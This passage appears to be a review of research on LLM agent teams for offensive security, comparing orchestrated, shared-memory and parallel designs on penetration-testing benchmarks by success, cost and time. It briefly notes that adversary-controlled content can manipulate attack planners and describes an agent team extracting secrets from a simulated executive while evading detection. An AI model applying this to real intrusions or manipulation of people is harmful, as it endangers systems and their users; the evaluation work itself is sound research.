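Incalmo's tasks depend much more on each other. In one run on the Equifax network, the planner first took over a web server that gave it no way to get further. It then took over another, where it found login details for the databases. Extra agents might have explored both servers at once, but they would still have had to find the login details before using them. After that, the 48 databases were separate targets. If, to use invented numbers, finding the login details took 20 minutes and copying each database took one, a single agent would need 68 minutes, while 48 agents could finish in 21,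 the minimum for any number of agents.

The layout of a network determines how much of an attack can run concurrently. In one of Singer and colleagues' chain networks, each machine holds login details for one other machine, so the attacker has to go through them one by one. In a star network of the same size, every machine has a directly exploitable weakness, so a team could divide the machines freely. Another layout has 15 web servers that each hold the login details for a different database, which allows 15 two-step attacks side by side. The number of machines is therefore a poor guide to how many agents would be useful. Singer and colleagues didn't compare sequential and concurrent versions of Incalmo, so the time saved by working concurrently is unknown.

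*RangeFactory*, a 2026 system for generating test networks, helps separate the effects of network size from those of attack length. Its developers built 287 ordered attack chains and placed each in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. Enlarging the network around the same chain had a moderate effect on success but greatly increased the effort agents spent exploring irrelevant machines. Extra agents could share that exploration but would still have to complete every step in the chain.

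### When the orchestrator is wrong

An orchestrator is a single point of failure because every specialist depends on its choices. Without direction, the same specialists in the random version of HPTSA achieved about a sixth as much within five attempts. A centrally planned design also scored poorly in a later controlled test of five arrangements.

In CVE-Bench, a database specialist used its automatic tool to confirm a weakness and reported this, but the supervisor told it to continue by hand. After 12 failed attempts, the supervisor changed its instructions and the specialist went back to the tool, which quickly extracted the data. The specialist already had the skill and information it needed, so this was a coordination failure, though it only delayed the attack.

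Incalmo's planner made other kinds of mistakes, some of them because it didn't consult the common record. In some trials it obtained one critical asset and stopped. In many, it failed to ask the route service for further paths, which helps explain why Incalmo reached every critical asset on only 9 of the 40 networks. In one trial, a smaller model took over all 15 web servers twice and lost 35 minutes.

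The record may also create risks, because if the software that updates it misreads an output, the planner and every task program will work from the same error. An opponent could also cause errors deliberately. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath warn that attack agents take in material from systems an adversary controls, and that this material can be used to manipulate a planner. Singer and colleagues did not include defenders in their tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a 2026 study, begins to fill that gap by adding defending agents to networks from Incalmo's benchmark.

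Incalmo failed in all five trials on three of the 40 networks. Each of these networks required one scan from outside and another from a machine inside, and the planner did not seem to take into account that the two scans could give different results.

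## CAESAR and two component studies: what sharing information adds

HPTSA's specialists report only to their manager, and each VulnBot phase starts from a summary of the phase before. CAESAR, a system for capture-the-flag challenges, instead keeps a shared record that its agents consult throughout an attack. *When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that CAESAR solved far more challenges than single agents using the same models. But CAESAR differs from those agents in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from sharing information. Two studies that compared systems with and without particular components give some evidence on this.

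### Five roles working in rounds

CAESAR has five roles. A Detective examines the target and collects evidence, a Strategist proposes several lines of attack, and a General picks one. Executors carry out the plan, and a Validator judges the results. If the attack fails, another round begins, and the common record now includes whatever the Validator chose to keep.

The General gives each proposed plan a score:

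U = w₁p − w₂c − w₃t − w₄r

Here p is the estimated chance of success, c is the expected number of tokens used (the units of text that a model processes), t is the expected time and r is the expected risk of detection. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each of these matters. The General rules out any plan that exceeds a limit on tokens, time or risk and picks the highest-scoring plan that remains. It bases its estimates on the record, so a method that failed in one round should score lower in the next. The test challenges had no defenders, so they provided no way to check the accuracy of the risk estimates.

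CAESAR's roles share information but work one after another. Each of the five Executors specialises in one category of challenge, so the tests provide little evidence about agents working at the same time. CAESAR is closer to a repeating pipeline with a memory that lasts from round to round.

### Why the record accepts only checked entries

One misread output in CAESAR's record, as in Incalmo's, could mislead every agent that relies on it, and most of those agents would never see the original output.

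CAESAR therefore separates temporary notes from lasting ones. During a round, each role writes to its own part of a workspace, which CAESAR deletes when the round ends. Only the Validator can write to the lasting record, which stores reusable attack patterns, notes on what each Executor can do with its tools, and feedback on how well each role performed.

Restricting write access prevents agents from approving their own work or overwriting each other's entries. The Validator must confirm an Executor's reported success before other agents rely on it. All roles read the same frozen copy of the record during a round, so the Strategist and the General plan from the same version. Each entry links to the output it came from, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

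The Validator scores each item with a weighted average of three values: whether repeating the action gives the same result (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't), how similar the item is to patterns already in the record, and how much it contributed to the round's outcome. Items that score above a threshold enter the record.

Qi and colleagues argue that this keeps unvalidated material out of later rounds, but a validated item can still be false. Depending on the weights and the threshold, an item could enter the record even if its result didn't repeat. The similarity score also makes a false entry easier to accept if a similar one is already in the record. Repeated failure is also weak evidence of a dead end, because a mistyped command fails every time.

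The newest version of PentestGPT has a stricter but narrower check. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Big Enough to Break Out* that ordinary code accepts an observation only if it is an exact excerpt from real output. This stops an agent from inventing evidence, but not from misunderstanding it.

### CAESAR's results on 25 challenges

Qi and colleagues took 25 challenges from a 2021 competition, five in each of five categories: reverse engineering, memory corruption, cryptography, web applications and miscellaneous puzzles. They ran each challenge five times with CAESAR and five times with a single agent, using four models. The totals below follow from the success rates they report for each challenge.

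| Model | Runs solved by a single agent (of 125) | Runs solved by CAESAR (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 56 |
| Grok-4 | 12 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 19 |

CAESAR did better with every model. Qi and colleagues conclude that coordination contributed more than model capability, but CAESAR's results also varied threefold depending on the model.

The CAESAR paper reports larger gains on challenges that require combining several steps into one exploit. For example, GPT-5 went from one success in five runs to four on one memory-corruption challenge. But the evidence for a general pattern is thin. With GPT-5, CAESAR added ten successful runs in memory corruption, nine each in reverse engineering, web and miscellaneous challenges, and seven in cryptography. The largest gain on any challenge was three more successes in five runs, and every category had at least one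 challenge with that gain.

The five runs were probably not independent, because the record seems to have carried over from one to the next. In its first run with GPT-5, CAESAR solved about two of the five web challenges, one of the five memory-corruption challenges and none of the reverse-engineering ones. By the fifth run, it solved about four web, three memory-corruption and four reverse-engineering challenges. The single agent's average success rates in these categories were 28%, 8% and 0%, so most of CAESAR's lead appeared only after it had already tried the challenges. A real attacker can often retry a target too, but a single agent with notes from its earlier attempts might also have improved, and the study doesn't include that comparison.

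Qi and colleagues also credit CAESAR with more stable performance. With GPT-5, however, CAESAR succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 21 of the 25 challenges, compared with 7 for the single agent. The single agent was more consistent mainly because it failed every run on the other 18.

CAESAR and the single agent had the same models, tools and one-hour limit, but the single agent had much less room for trial and error because a person ran its commands and copied back the output. CAESAR ran its own commands. In one example, its log contained 934 commands, far more than a person could run and report in an hour.

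The human operator also makes the time savings hard to interpret. GPT-5 averaged 24 to 30 minutes per challenge in CAESAR and 46 to 65 minutes alone, even though the limit was one hour. Qi and colleagues don't report token or dollar costs. Five roles working over repeated rounds presumably need many more model calls than one agent, and the same money might have bought the single agent several more attempts.

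In a second experiment, CAESAR tried to obtain three secrets by talking to an executive simulated by a language model. Over ten rounds, the team obtained 14 secrets in total and a single agent obtained 7. The executive detected the team in six rounds and the single agent in two, which contradicts Qi and colleagues' description of the team as stealthier.

### Adding memory and messages separately

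Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, came closer to isolating the effect of sharing. They took three GPT-4-based penetration-testing systems that divide work among several components and added five functions to each, one at a time. One function was a shared memory of earlier results, and another passed structured messages from one component to the next. The test targets had 204 subtasks in total.

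| System | Subtasks completed without additions | Gain from common memory | Gain from messages | Gain from adaptive planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | 12.3 points | 15.6 points | 27.1 points |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | 13.7 points | 16.2 points | 11.0 points |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | 4.2 points | 11.8 points | 20.3 points |

Messages helped all three systems more than common memory did. PenHeal, which already kept track of its context fairly well, gained least from common memory. Adaptive planning, which lets a system revise its plan after a failure, helped AutoAttacker and PenHeal more than either form of sharing did. Of the other two functions, rules against unnecessary tool use added 6.6 to 14.1 points, and real-time monitoring added 5 points to each system.

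The precise figures warrant caution because, for each system, the original score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Five separate measurements would rarely do this for one system, let alone three. Huang and colleagues may have assigned each failure to the function that would fix it, in which case the figures show the sources of failure better than the effect of each function. The study also used the same model throughout but set no common limit on total model calls or tokens, so the enhanced systems may simply have done more work.

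Dividing work among agents splits up findings that a single agent would have in one context, and part of the gain from messages comes from fixing this. Huang and colleagues found that single agents generally preserved context better than the unmodified multi-component systems. They also list a single GPT-4 agent at 72.7%, above the listed scores of all three systems, but that figure is an average over seven task categories. The same calculation gives about 69% for PentestGPT and 73% for PenHeal, so the 72.7% figure is not good evidence that the single agent performed better.

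More recent tests of memory have had mixed results. Lovelace and colleagues gave two versions of PentestGPT an additional record of what they had already explored, keeping the model the same within each comparison. Neither version solved more targets. The newer one, using Claude Opus 4.8, had already solved all three practice machines without the record, and it made no repeat searches that the record could have prevented. The tests were small, with at most five trials per condition.

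On a longer target, the newer system, this time using Claude Opus 5, failed all three runs without the additional record. It never repeated a task with the same objective, so forgetting doesn't seem to have been the problem. It kept creating new tests of the same two services and rarely tried to exploit anything.

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), however, a memory component raised PentestGPT-v2's score from 77 to 85 on XBOW, a set of web challenges. It also helped the system take over a fourth machine in a test network by preserving login details from earlier in the attack. Since PentestGPT-v2 is nominally a single agent, these results are evidence for keeping information rather than sharing it. Memory seems to help when an attack is long enough for an agent to lose information it needs later.

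### Sharing a plan

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on 30 of the XBOW challenges. The first was a single executor. The second added an evaluator that could reject an action before it ran. The third also had a planner, which explored the website and gave the same plan to the executor and the evaluator.

All three systems used GPT-5 and attempted each challenge three times. For comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, once per challenge with Claude Opus 4.5.

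| System | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |
| Claude Code | 19 | Not tested | 19 of 30 | $1.26 | 4.7 minutes |

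The additional agents made success more consistent but did not increase the number of challenges solved at least once. They also reduced the average number of steps from 32 to 24 and the cost by about a third. Without a plan, the evaluator had to judge each action in isolation, and the executor often got sidetracked by irrelevant searches. Planning also led the system to give up earlier on challenges it couldn't solve. However, running the planner and evaluator on every challenge, even the easy ones, took extra time.

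All three systems used the same model and 50-step limit, although evaluator calls didn't count towards the limit. The larger teams cost less, so greater spending can't explain the improved consistency. The improvement was modest, at eight more successful runs out of 90. The model mattered much more, since the single executor solved only 9 challenges with the older GPT-4.1.

The four-way tie at 19 also understates Claude Code's performance, because it had only one attempt at each challenge, while the planner system solved about 18 per run on average. Claude Code used a different model, so this doesn't show that its design was better, but it did well while rarely creating additional agents. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, likewise found that unmodified Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 substantially outperformed all earlier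 penetration-testing systems.

Claude Code and the planner system had trouble with the same kinds of challenge:

- In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. The planner recognised this weakness every time, but the agents had no browser in which to carry out the attack.
- Blind SQL injection and some command injection require a long series of attempts, each depending on the last. The growing history filled the context and made the agents' reasoning less reliable.
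- Business logic flaws let an attacker misuse a website's normal procedures. The agents tended to look for familiar technical flaws instead of working out how the site was supposed to operate.
- Race conditions depend on several requests arriving at almost the same moment. The three custom systems could only act one step at a time, and Claude Code could have started several agents but did not recognise the need.

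Better sharing would probably not have solved most of these challenges. The planner identified the right weakness in 23 of the 30, and the other agents exploited 19 of those. No agent found the weakness in the remaining seven, so the agents had nothing useful to share. All the models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may well solve more.

### How false findings spread

The most direct measurements of how false information spreads come from general agent teams rather than attack systems. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced one false statement into teams with different communication patterns. The statement eventually reached between 82% and 100% of the agents.

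Such errors can go unnoticed for several steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), failures took a median of five recorded hops from origin to visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. Misread observations tended to travel further than invented facts, which matters for attack agents because they spend much of their time interpreting tool output.

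A shared record can make the problem worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites evidence that harmful entries spread more readily through shared memory than through separate memories. An evaluator can also pass its biases to later agents through the records it writes. This is a particular concern for CAESAR because a single Validator writes every lasting entry.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking new entries to a shared memory helps. Six agents worked for six rounds and wrote claims to a common store. Another agent then answered questions using only that store. When the store contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this last agent repeated the claim 97 to 99% of the time.

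Most of the checks were poor at separating true claims from false ones. When Claude Opus 5 judged the entries, it accepted 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones, which made the record smaller but no more accurate. A rule that favoured authoritative sources accepted only 12 to 16% of false claims, but also rejected more than half of the true ones. Counting how many agents agreed was unreliable, because several agents could be repeating the same mistake.

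The judges in Li and colleagues' experiment had only written evidence, but attack agents can test many claims against the target, for example by trying a password on an account. This is the best argument for CAESAR's practice of repeating actions before recording them. Repeating an action works less well for negative findings, such as the claim that a service has no exploitable weakness. One failed attack can't establish that, and if the claim enters the record, every agent may stop looking for a weakness.

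### The cost of keeping and reading a record

Using a common record also takes time, money and context. For example, if five hypothetical agents each take 30 steps and read a 2,000-token record at every step, they process 300,000 tokens from reading the record alone.

The amount of extra computation depends heavily on how a system updates the record. In the older PentestGPT, Lovelace and colleagues had the model write the new entries, which required an additional call in every cycle. Average reasoning time rose from 99 to 287 seconds per cycle, and results did not improve. In the newer version, ordinary code copied findings into the record without calling the model. Reading the record still increased the supervising agent's output by about 18% per decision on the simplest target.

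Limiting what each agent reads also helps. *PatchBoard* (2026) used simulated household tasks to test a system that checks updates and restricts each agent's view of the record. A plain shared board solved fewer tasks and cost much more per success. Removing the restricted views caused one of the largest drops in PatchBoard's success rate.

Lovelace and colleagues ran into this problem when they let the executing agent consult the record during an attack. In one task with a tight limit on turns, the agent used so many on lookups that it finished one step short of full control of the machine. They then allowed only the supervising agent to read the record.

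## One controlled test: five ways to organise agents on the same 20 targets

Comparisons of HPTSA, Incalmo or CAESAR with a single agent change several things at once, such as the tools, the number of attempts or who types the commands. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, came closer to changing only how the agents were organised. They built five arrangements from the same prompts and tools, then ran each on the same 20 targets with the same models and limits. Three agents that didn't communicate with each other found the most weaknesses. A single agent found fewer but was the cheapest and fastest, and a system with a central planner found the fewest.

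### Targets and scoring

The targets are small programs, each with one deliberate weakness that an attacker can reach over a network. No two have the same type of weakness. Ten are Python web services, and the other ten, the "binary" targets, are C programs. The programs range from 15 to 44 lines and total 551 lines.

Each arrangement attempted every target twice, once white-box and once black-box, and the agents could interact with the running program both times. David and Gervais did this with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each of the 600 combinations of arrangement, model, target and access ran once.

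Software without a language model scored the results against the known answers. If the agents named the right type of weakness but no test confirmed it, the run counted as a partial success instead of a validated finding. There were 299 validated findings (49.8% of runs), 49 partial successes and 252 inconclusive runs. These account for all 600 runs, so no run ended with a wrong finding that had passed the test.

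### The arrangements as implemented

The names of the arrangements suggest richer teamwork than the software carried out, and David and Gervais are open about this.

- The single agent writes an ordered list of suspected weaknesses. It tests them one after another until a test succeeds or the list runs out.
- Independent parallel runs use three such agents. Each writes and tests its own list without contact with the others. The system then keeps the best result, preferring a confirmed weakness and, after that, the agent with the most confidence.
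- In peer voting, three agents examine the target separately and each votes for one suspected weakness. The system tests the winner and, if that fails, the runner-up.
- The central planner also writes an ordered list, but passes on only the first entry. A specialist tests that weakness, and a validator repeats a successful test.
- In the two-branch hybrid, a planner and a second agent each write a list. One branch tests the planner's first choice and the other tests a single alternative. The system keeps the better result, and a validator may check it again.

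The validators in the last two arrangements can only recheck a weakness that another agent has chosen, and can't send the team to look for a different one.

### Results by arrangement and access

| Arrangement | Validated findings in 120 runs | Success rate | Cost per validated finding | Median time to first validated finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 61 | 50.8% | $0.058 | 53.0 s |
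| Independent parallel runs | 77 | 64.2% | $0.143 | 111.9 s |
| Peer voting | 55 | 45.8% | $0.212 | 98.3 s |
| Central planner | 44 | 36.7% | $0.115 | 110.8 s |
| Two-branch hybrid | 62 | 51.7% | $0.155 | 169.0 s |

The cost figure divides the cost of all an arrangement's runs, including the failures, by its number of validated findings.

The arrangement affected success much more than the model did. The best and worst arrangements were 27.5 points apart, while the three models ranged only from 47.5% for Claude Opus 4 to 52.0% for Kimi K2. In the comparison by Bouchari and colleagues, by contrast, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 roughly doubled the number of challenges a single agent solved. The models in this test differed more in cost, as a validated finding cost $0.258 with GPT-5.2 and $0.047 with Kimi K2.

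Target type and access affected success even more than the arrangement of agents did. Agents succeeded in 74.3% of runs on web targets and 25.3% on binary ones, and in 67.0% of white-box runs and 32.7% of black-box runs. The next table splits each arrangement's success rate by access, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Arrangement | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.3% (50.0–85.0) | 33.3% (16.7–51.7) |
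| Independent parallel runs | 75.0% (56.7–90.0) | 53.3% (33.3–73.3) |
| Peer voting | 66.7% (46.7–85.0) | 25.0% (10.0–41.7) |
| Central planner | 53.3% (33.3–73.3) | 20.0% (8.3–35.0) |
| Two-branch hybrid | 71.7% (53.3–88.3) | 31.7% (15.0–48.3) |

To calculate the intervals, David and Gervais redrew the set of 20 targets at random 10,000 times and recorded how much the success rates moved. The intervals are wide because one draw of 20 may contain many more easy targets than another. By their figures, only peer voting and the hybrid have white-box and black-box intervals that don't overlap, though they write that this is true of four of the five arrangements. Source code still raised every arrangement's success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

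All five arrangements faced the same targets, so comparing two of them target by target removes much of the noise and can separate them even when their intervals overlap. Compared this way, parallel runs beat the single agent by 20.0 points in black-box testing (interval 8.3 to 33.3) but by only 6.7 points in white-box testing (0.0 to 15.0), so this advantage is fairly secure without source code and doubtful with it. Their lead over the central planner is clear in both cases, at 33.3 points black-box (18.3 to 48.3) and 21.7 points white-box (6.7 to 38.3).

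The results for individual targets help explain the difference. Each of the 40 combinations of target and access had 15 runs, one for every pairing of arrangement and model. In 11 combinations all 15 runs succeeded, and in another 11 none did, so the choice of arrangement could only matter in the other 18. Eleven of those were black-box and seven were white-box, so there was less room for one arrangement to beat another when the agents had the source code.

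The gaps between arrangements were much larger within those 18 combinations than in the averages. The parallel arrangement succeeded in 44 of 54 runs (81%), the hybrid in 29 (54%), the single agent in 28 (52%), peer voting in 22 (41%) and the central planner in 11 (20%).

### Coverage, cost and time

Parallel runs cost about 9 cents each on average, while single-agent runs cost about 3 cents. Over 120 runs, the two additional agents produced 16 more validated findings for about $7.50. That is 47 cents per extra finding, eight times the single agent's average cost per finding.

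Whether parallel runs are worth the extra money depends on what the attacker wants. For an attacker with thousands of interchangeable targets, a single agent is the better value. At the rates in this experiment, $92 would pay for a single agent to try about 3,100 targets, yielding nearly 1,600 validated findings, or for parallel runs against 1,000 targets, yielding about 640. An attacker who needs to get into one particular system would have more reason to pay for parallel runs, because easy successes elsewhere don't help.

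The whole 600-run experiment cost $40.88 in model fees, so money would hardly limit anyone attacking targets of this size. The risk of detection might matter more, but David and Gervais did not measure it.

Additional successes become more expensive for single agents as well as teams. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested single agents on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. With a limit of $0.80 per attempt, the model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of them at $1.03 per solved challenge. Raising the limit to $2.10 increased the success rate to 86.4% and the cost to $1.45 per solved challenge, so each additional solved challenge cost about $4.60. In both experiments, the agents achieved the cheap successes first, and most of the further searching was on hard targets.

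Some of the cost of parallel runs was avoidable. If the three agents had taken turns and stopped at the first confirmed weakness, they would have had the same chance of success. The published success rates for each target imply that they would have needed about 1.9 attempts on average instead of three. The saving in dollars would probably be smaller than the saving in attempts, because failures tend to cost more than successes. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025), which describes MAPTA, an earlier system by David and Gervais, reports a median cost of $0.073 for successful attempts and $0.357 for failed ones.

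The median time doubled, which is harder to interpret because three agents that start together should reach a first success at least as early as one agent would on the same target. One likely reason is that the system has to compare all three results before keeping the best. Another is that the medians cover only successful runs, and the extra successes probably came from targets that take longer. So the figures don't show that parallel work is slow in itself. An attacker who acted on the first confirmed weakness might well finish sooner than with a single agent.

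The hybrid produced one more validated finding than the single agent, but it cost almost three times as much per run and had more than three times the median delay. No arrangement came first on coverage, cost and time together, so David and Gervais propose software that would learn to choose an arrangement for each task.

### Why three attempts fell short of 88%

The single agent succeeded in 50.8% of its runs. At that rate, at least one of three fully independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.492³). The measured rate for three parallel agents was 64.2%.

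Most of the shortfall comes from the 11 combinations of target and access in which no run succeeded. These are more than a quarter of the total, so an arrangement that succeeded in every other run would still have reached only 72.5%. The parallel arrangement did well against that limit, with validated findings in 77 of the 87 runs where success seems to have been possible.

Differences among the remaining targets explain the rest. The 88% figure treats every target as equally hard. A better estimate calculates the chance of success separately for each target and then takes the average:

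average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)³

Here pᵢ is the chance that one attempt succeeds on target i, with white-box and black-box versions counted as separate targets. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines success over repeated attempts in the same way. David and Gervais publish a success rate for each target under each kind of access, pooled over the five arrangements. Putting those rates into the formula gives 63%, close to the measured 64.2%. The formula gives 77% for white-box testing alone, where the measured rate was 75.0%, and 49% for black-box testing, where it was 53.3%.

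This check is rough because the pooled rates include the parallel runs themselves and arrangements that did worse than the single agent. But the pooled average of 49.8% is close to the single agent's 50.8%, so using the pooled rates probably makes little difference. The three agents' attempts on any one target therefore seem to have been roughly independent. Their combined success rate fell short of 88% because the targets differed so much in difficulty.

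The single GPT-5 agent tested by Bouchari and colleagues fits the same pattern. It succeeded in half of its runs. If the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, three attempts at each would be expected to solve 87.5% of the challenges at least once, but the agent solved only 63%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chance of every attempt at a single task failing shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. But average success over many tasks can improve much more slowly, because the tasks with tiny success rates remain unsolved long after the others. The researchers found this pattern in mathematics problems and in attempts to get past models' safety training. If it holds for cyberattacks, a fourth or tenth parallel agent would add less than the second and third did.

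All 11 combinations without a success involved binary targets, and four programs account for eight of them. These four also produced all 49 partial successes. For two of these programs, the agents named the right type of weakness in every white-box run but no test confirmed it, so adding more agents to look for it could not have helped. Mixing models wouldn't have helped either, since all three models failed. The prompts may also have contributed to the failures, as they come from MAPTA, which David and Gervais designed for web applications.

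A target may still be solvable after 15 failures, because an arrangement with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail 15 times in a row almost half the time. More attempts, a better testing tool or a stronger model might have raised the 72.5% ceiling.

### How many guesses each arrangement could test

The arrangements rank almost exactly by how many suspected weaknesses each could test. The central planner could test one and succeeded 36.7% of the time. Peer voting and the hybrid could each test two, and succeeded 45.8% and 51.7% of the time. The single agent could work through a whole list and reached 50.8%, while parallel runs had three lists and reached 64.2%. Much of the apparent effect of organisation may therefore come from how soon each arrangement had to stop.

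The central planner is the clearest case, because the run ended if its first choice failed, even though it had written down other possibilities. The orchestrators in HPTSA and Incalmo could change course after a failure, so the 36.7% is weak evidence about orchestrators in general. David and Gervais did not test a version that let the planner continue down its list, which would have separated the effect of central planning from the effect of having a single guess.

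Peer voting is a better comparison for parallel runs because both start with three agents examining the same target. Their average costs per run were also close, at about 10 cents for peer voting and 9 cents for parallel runs, but parallel runs produced 22 more validated findings. Peer voting kept only the weakness each agent preferred. If the three agents preferred different weaknesses, the system never tested one of them, even if it was the right one. Since the agents could test their guesses directly, the vote mainly removed good ones.

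The low score for peer voting is weak evidence against collaboration because the peers exchanged only votes. They could not tell each other about an unusual response or a working password. The best arrangement, independent parallel runs, involved no sharing of findings either. The experiment shows that three separate searches can beat one, but leaves open whether three agents that share evidence during the search would do even better.

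The arrangements also spent different amounts. All had the same limits, including 30 minutes per run, but parallel runs used three times as much money as the single agent. A fairer comparison would give the single agent three times the budget, perhaps for a longer list or more persistent tests. Some general studies of agent teams equalise budgets this way.

Some evidence suggests that such an agent could be a strong competitor. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter parallel attempts at the same total budget. Parallel attempts helped most with questions that a model answers without tools, and least with tasks in a persistent environment, such as software engineering. The comparison did not include attack tasks, but an attacker's environment also persists from step to step, and a fresh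 attempt may have to repeat earlier work.

Recent models can also make good use of long attack attempts. In the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run with the higher limit cost around $10, roughly 150 times the average in David and Gervais's experiment.

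### Small programs with one weakness

None of the five arrangements was a long pipeline of specialists. The longest chain went from planner to specialist to validator and dealt with one suspected weakness throughout, so there was little chance for the loss of detail between phases that hurt VulnBot. The agents also did not have to explore a network or use one machine to reach the next.

The small programs also removed the main reason for dividing work, because a single agent can easily keep 44 lines of code and a short list of tests in its context. David and Gervais ran another 60 trials on two programs of more than 10,000 lines each, but excluded these from their main results because two targets are too few to support general claims.

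Real penetration testers usually look for many weaknesses in the same system, which changes what repeated runs can add. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used three applications in which experts had catalogued 108 weaknesses. One was an XBOW challenge with a single flag, yet the experts listed 20 weaknesses in it. No system found every weakness in a single run, which left many for later runs to find.

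Conde and colleagues then merged the findings of three independent runs. This nearly doubled the share of known weaknesses found by Strix, an open-source system using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its findings remained fairly accurate. PentAGI, another open-source system using the same model, produced so many false findings across its runs that its combined score, which gives accuracy more weight than coverage, fell below its average for single runs. The experiment by David and Gervais could show neither effect, because each target had only one weakness to find and the automatic tests removed wrong findings before they could accumulate.

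The test also used older models. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, a single agent using GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges at $1.16 each. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, a result that parallel attempts can't improve. With a current model, independent runs on programs as small as these 20 might add little coverage, and any gain would have to come from harder targets.

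## Do teams of agents beat one agent when budgets are equal?

The three parallel agents in David and Gervais's 600-run security test found the most weaknesses, but cost three times as much as the single agent. Several experiments on other kinds of work give one agent and a team the same budget. Their tasks range from financial analysis to factual questions, so the results can't be used to predict success rates for attacks, but they help separate the effect of organisation from that of spending. In most of them, one agent with the whole budget does about as well as a team, or better. The main exceptions are tasks that split into independent parts.

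### Divisible and sequential tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total limit on reasoning rounds, so each agent in a team had fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked without contact, and the system joined their answers at the end. Peers exchanged findings over several rounds. In the other two designs, an orchestrator directed the agents, and in one of these the agents could also message each other. The table gives each team's result relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

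| Task | Single agent's score | Independent agents | Peers exchanging findings | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

The financial questions were easy to divide because separate agents could study a company's filings, its regulatory news and its operations. In the Minecraft task, one agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. The orchestrated team assigned these steps to different agents, although only the crafting needed an agent, and used up its budget on messages. The average effect across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, with large gains on some tasks and large losses on others.

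Attacks include both work that agents can divide and work that they must do in sequence. An attacker can take the machines in Incalmo's star network in any order, so that work can be divided much like the financial questions. Incalmo's chain network is closer to the Minecraft task.

The sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, is the closest to cyberattack work because it includes security and system administration tasks. Independent agents scored 35.0% and the single agent 34.4%, a difference of about one success in 160 runs. The orchestrator scored 27.8%.

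David and Gervais left open whether agents that share evidence do better than agents that work separately. Peer agents beat independent agents on all five tasks in the table, which suggests that sharing helps. But Kim and colleagues' independent design combined the agents' answers without comparing them, whereas David and Gervais's system kept a result that a test had confirmed. Much of the gap between peer and independent agents may exist because the independent design had no step for choosing among answers.

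Kim and colleagues matched budgets by reasoning rounds, but they estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. So some of the teams' gain on financial questions may come from extra computation.

### A ceiling on the gains from teams

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent scores above about 45%. They derive this from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

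0.040 − 0.236P

P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression is zero when P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

The direction of this effect is better established than the threshold. The 0.040 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other number used to calculate the threshold is exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Peers improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9% on office tasks, and the orchestrator did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below the threshold.

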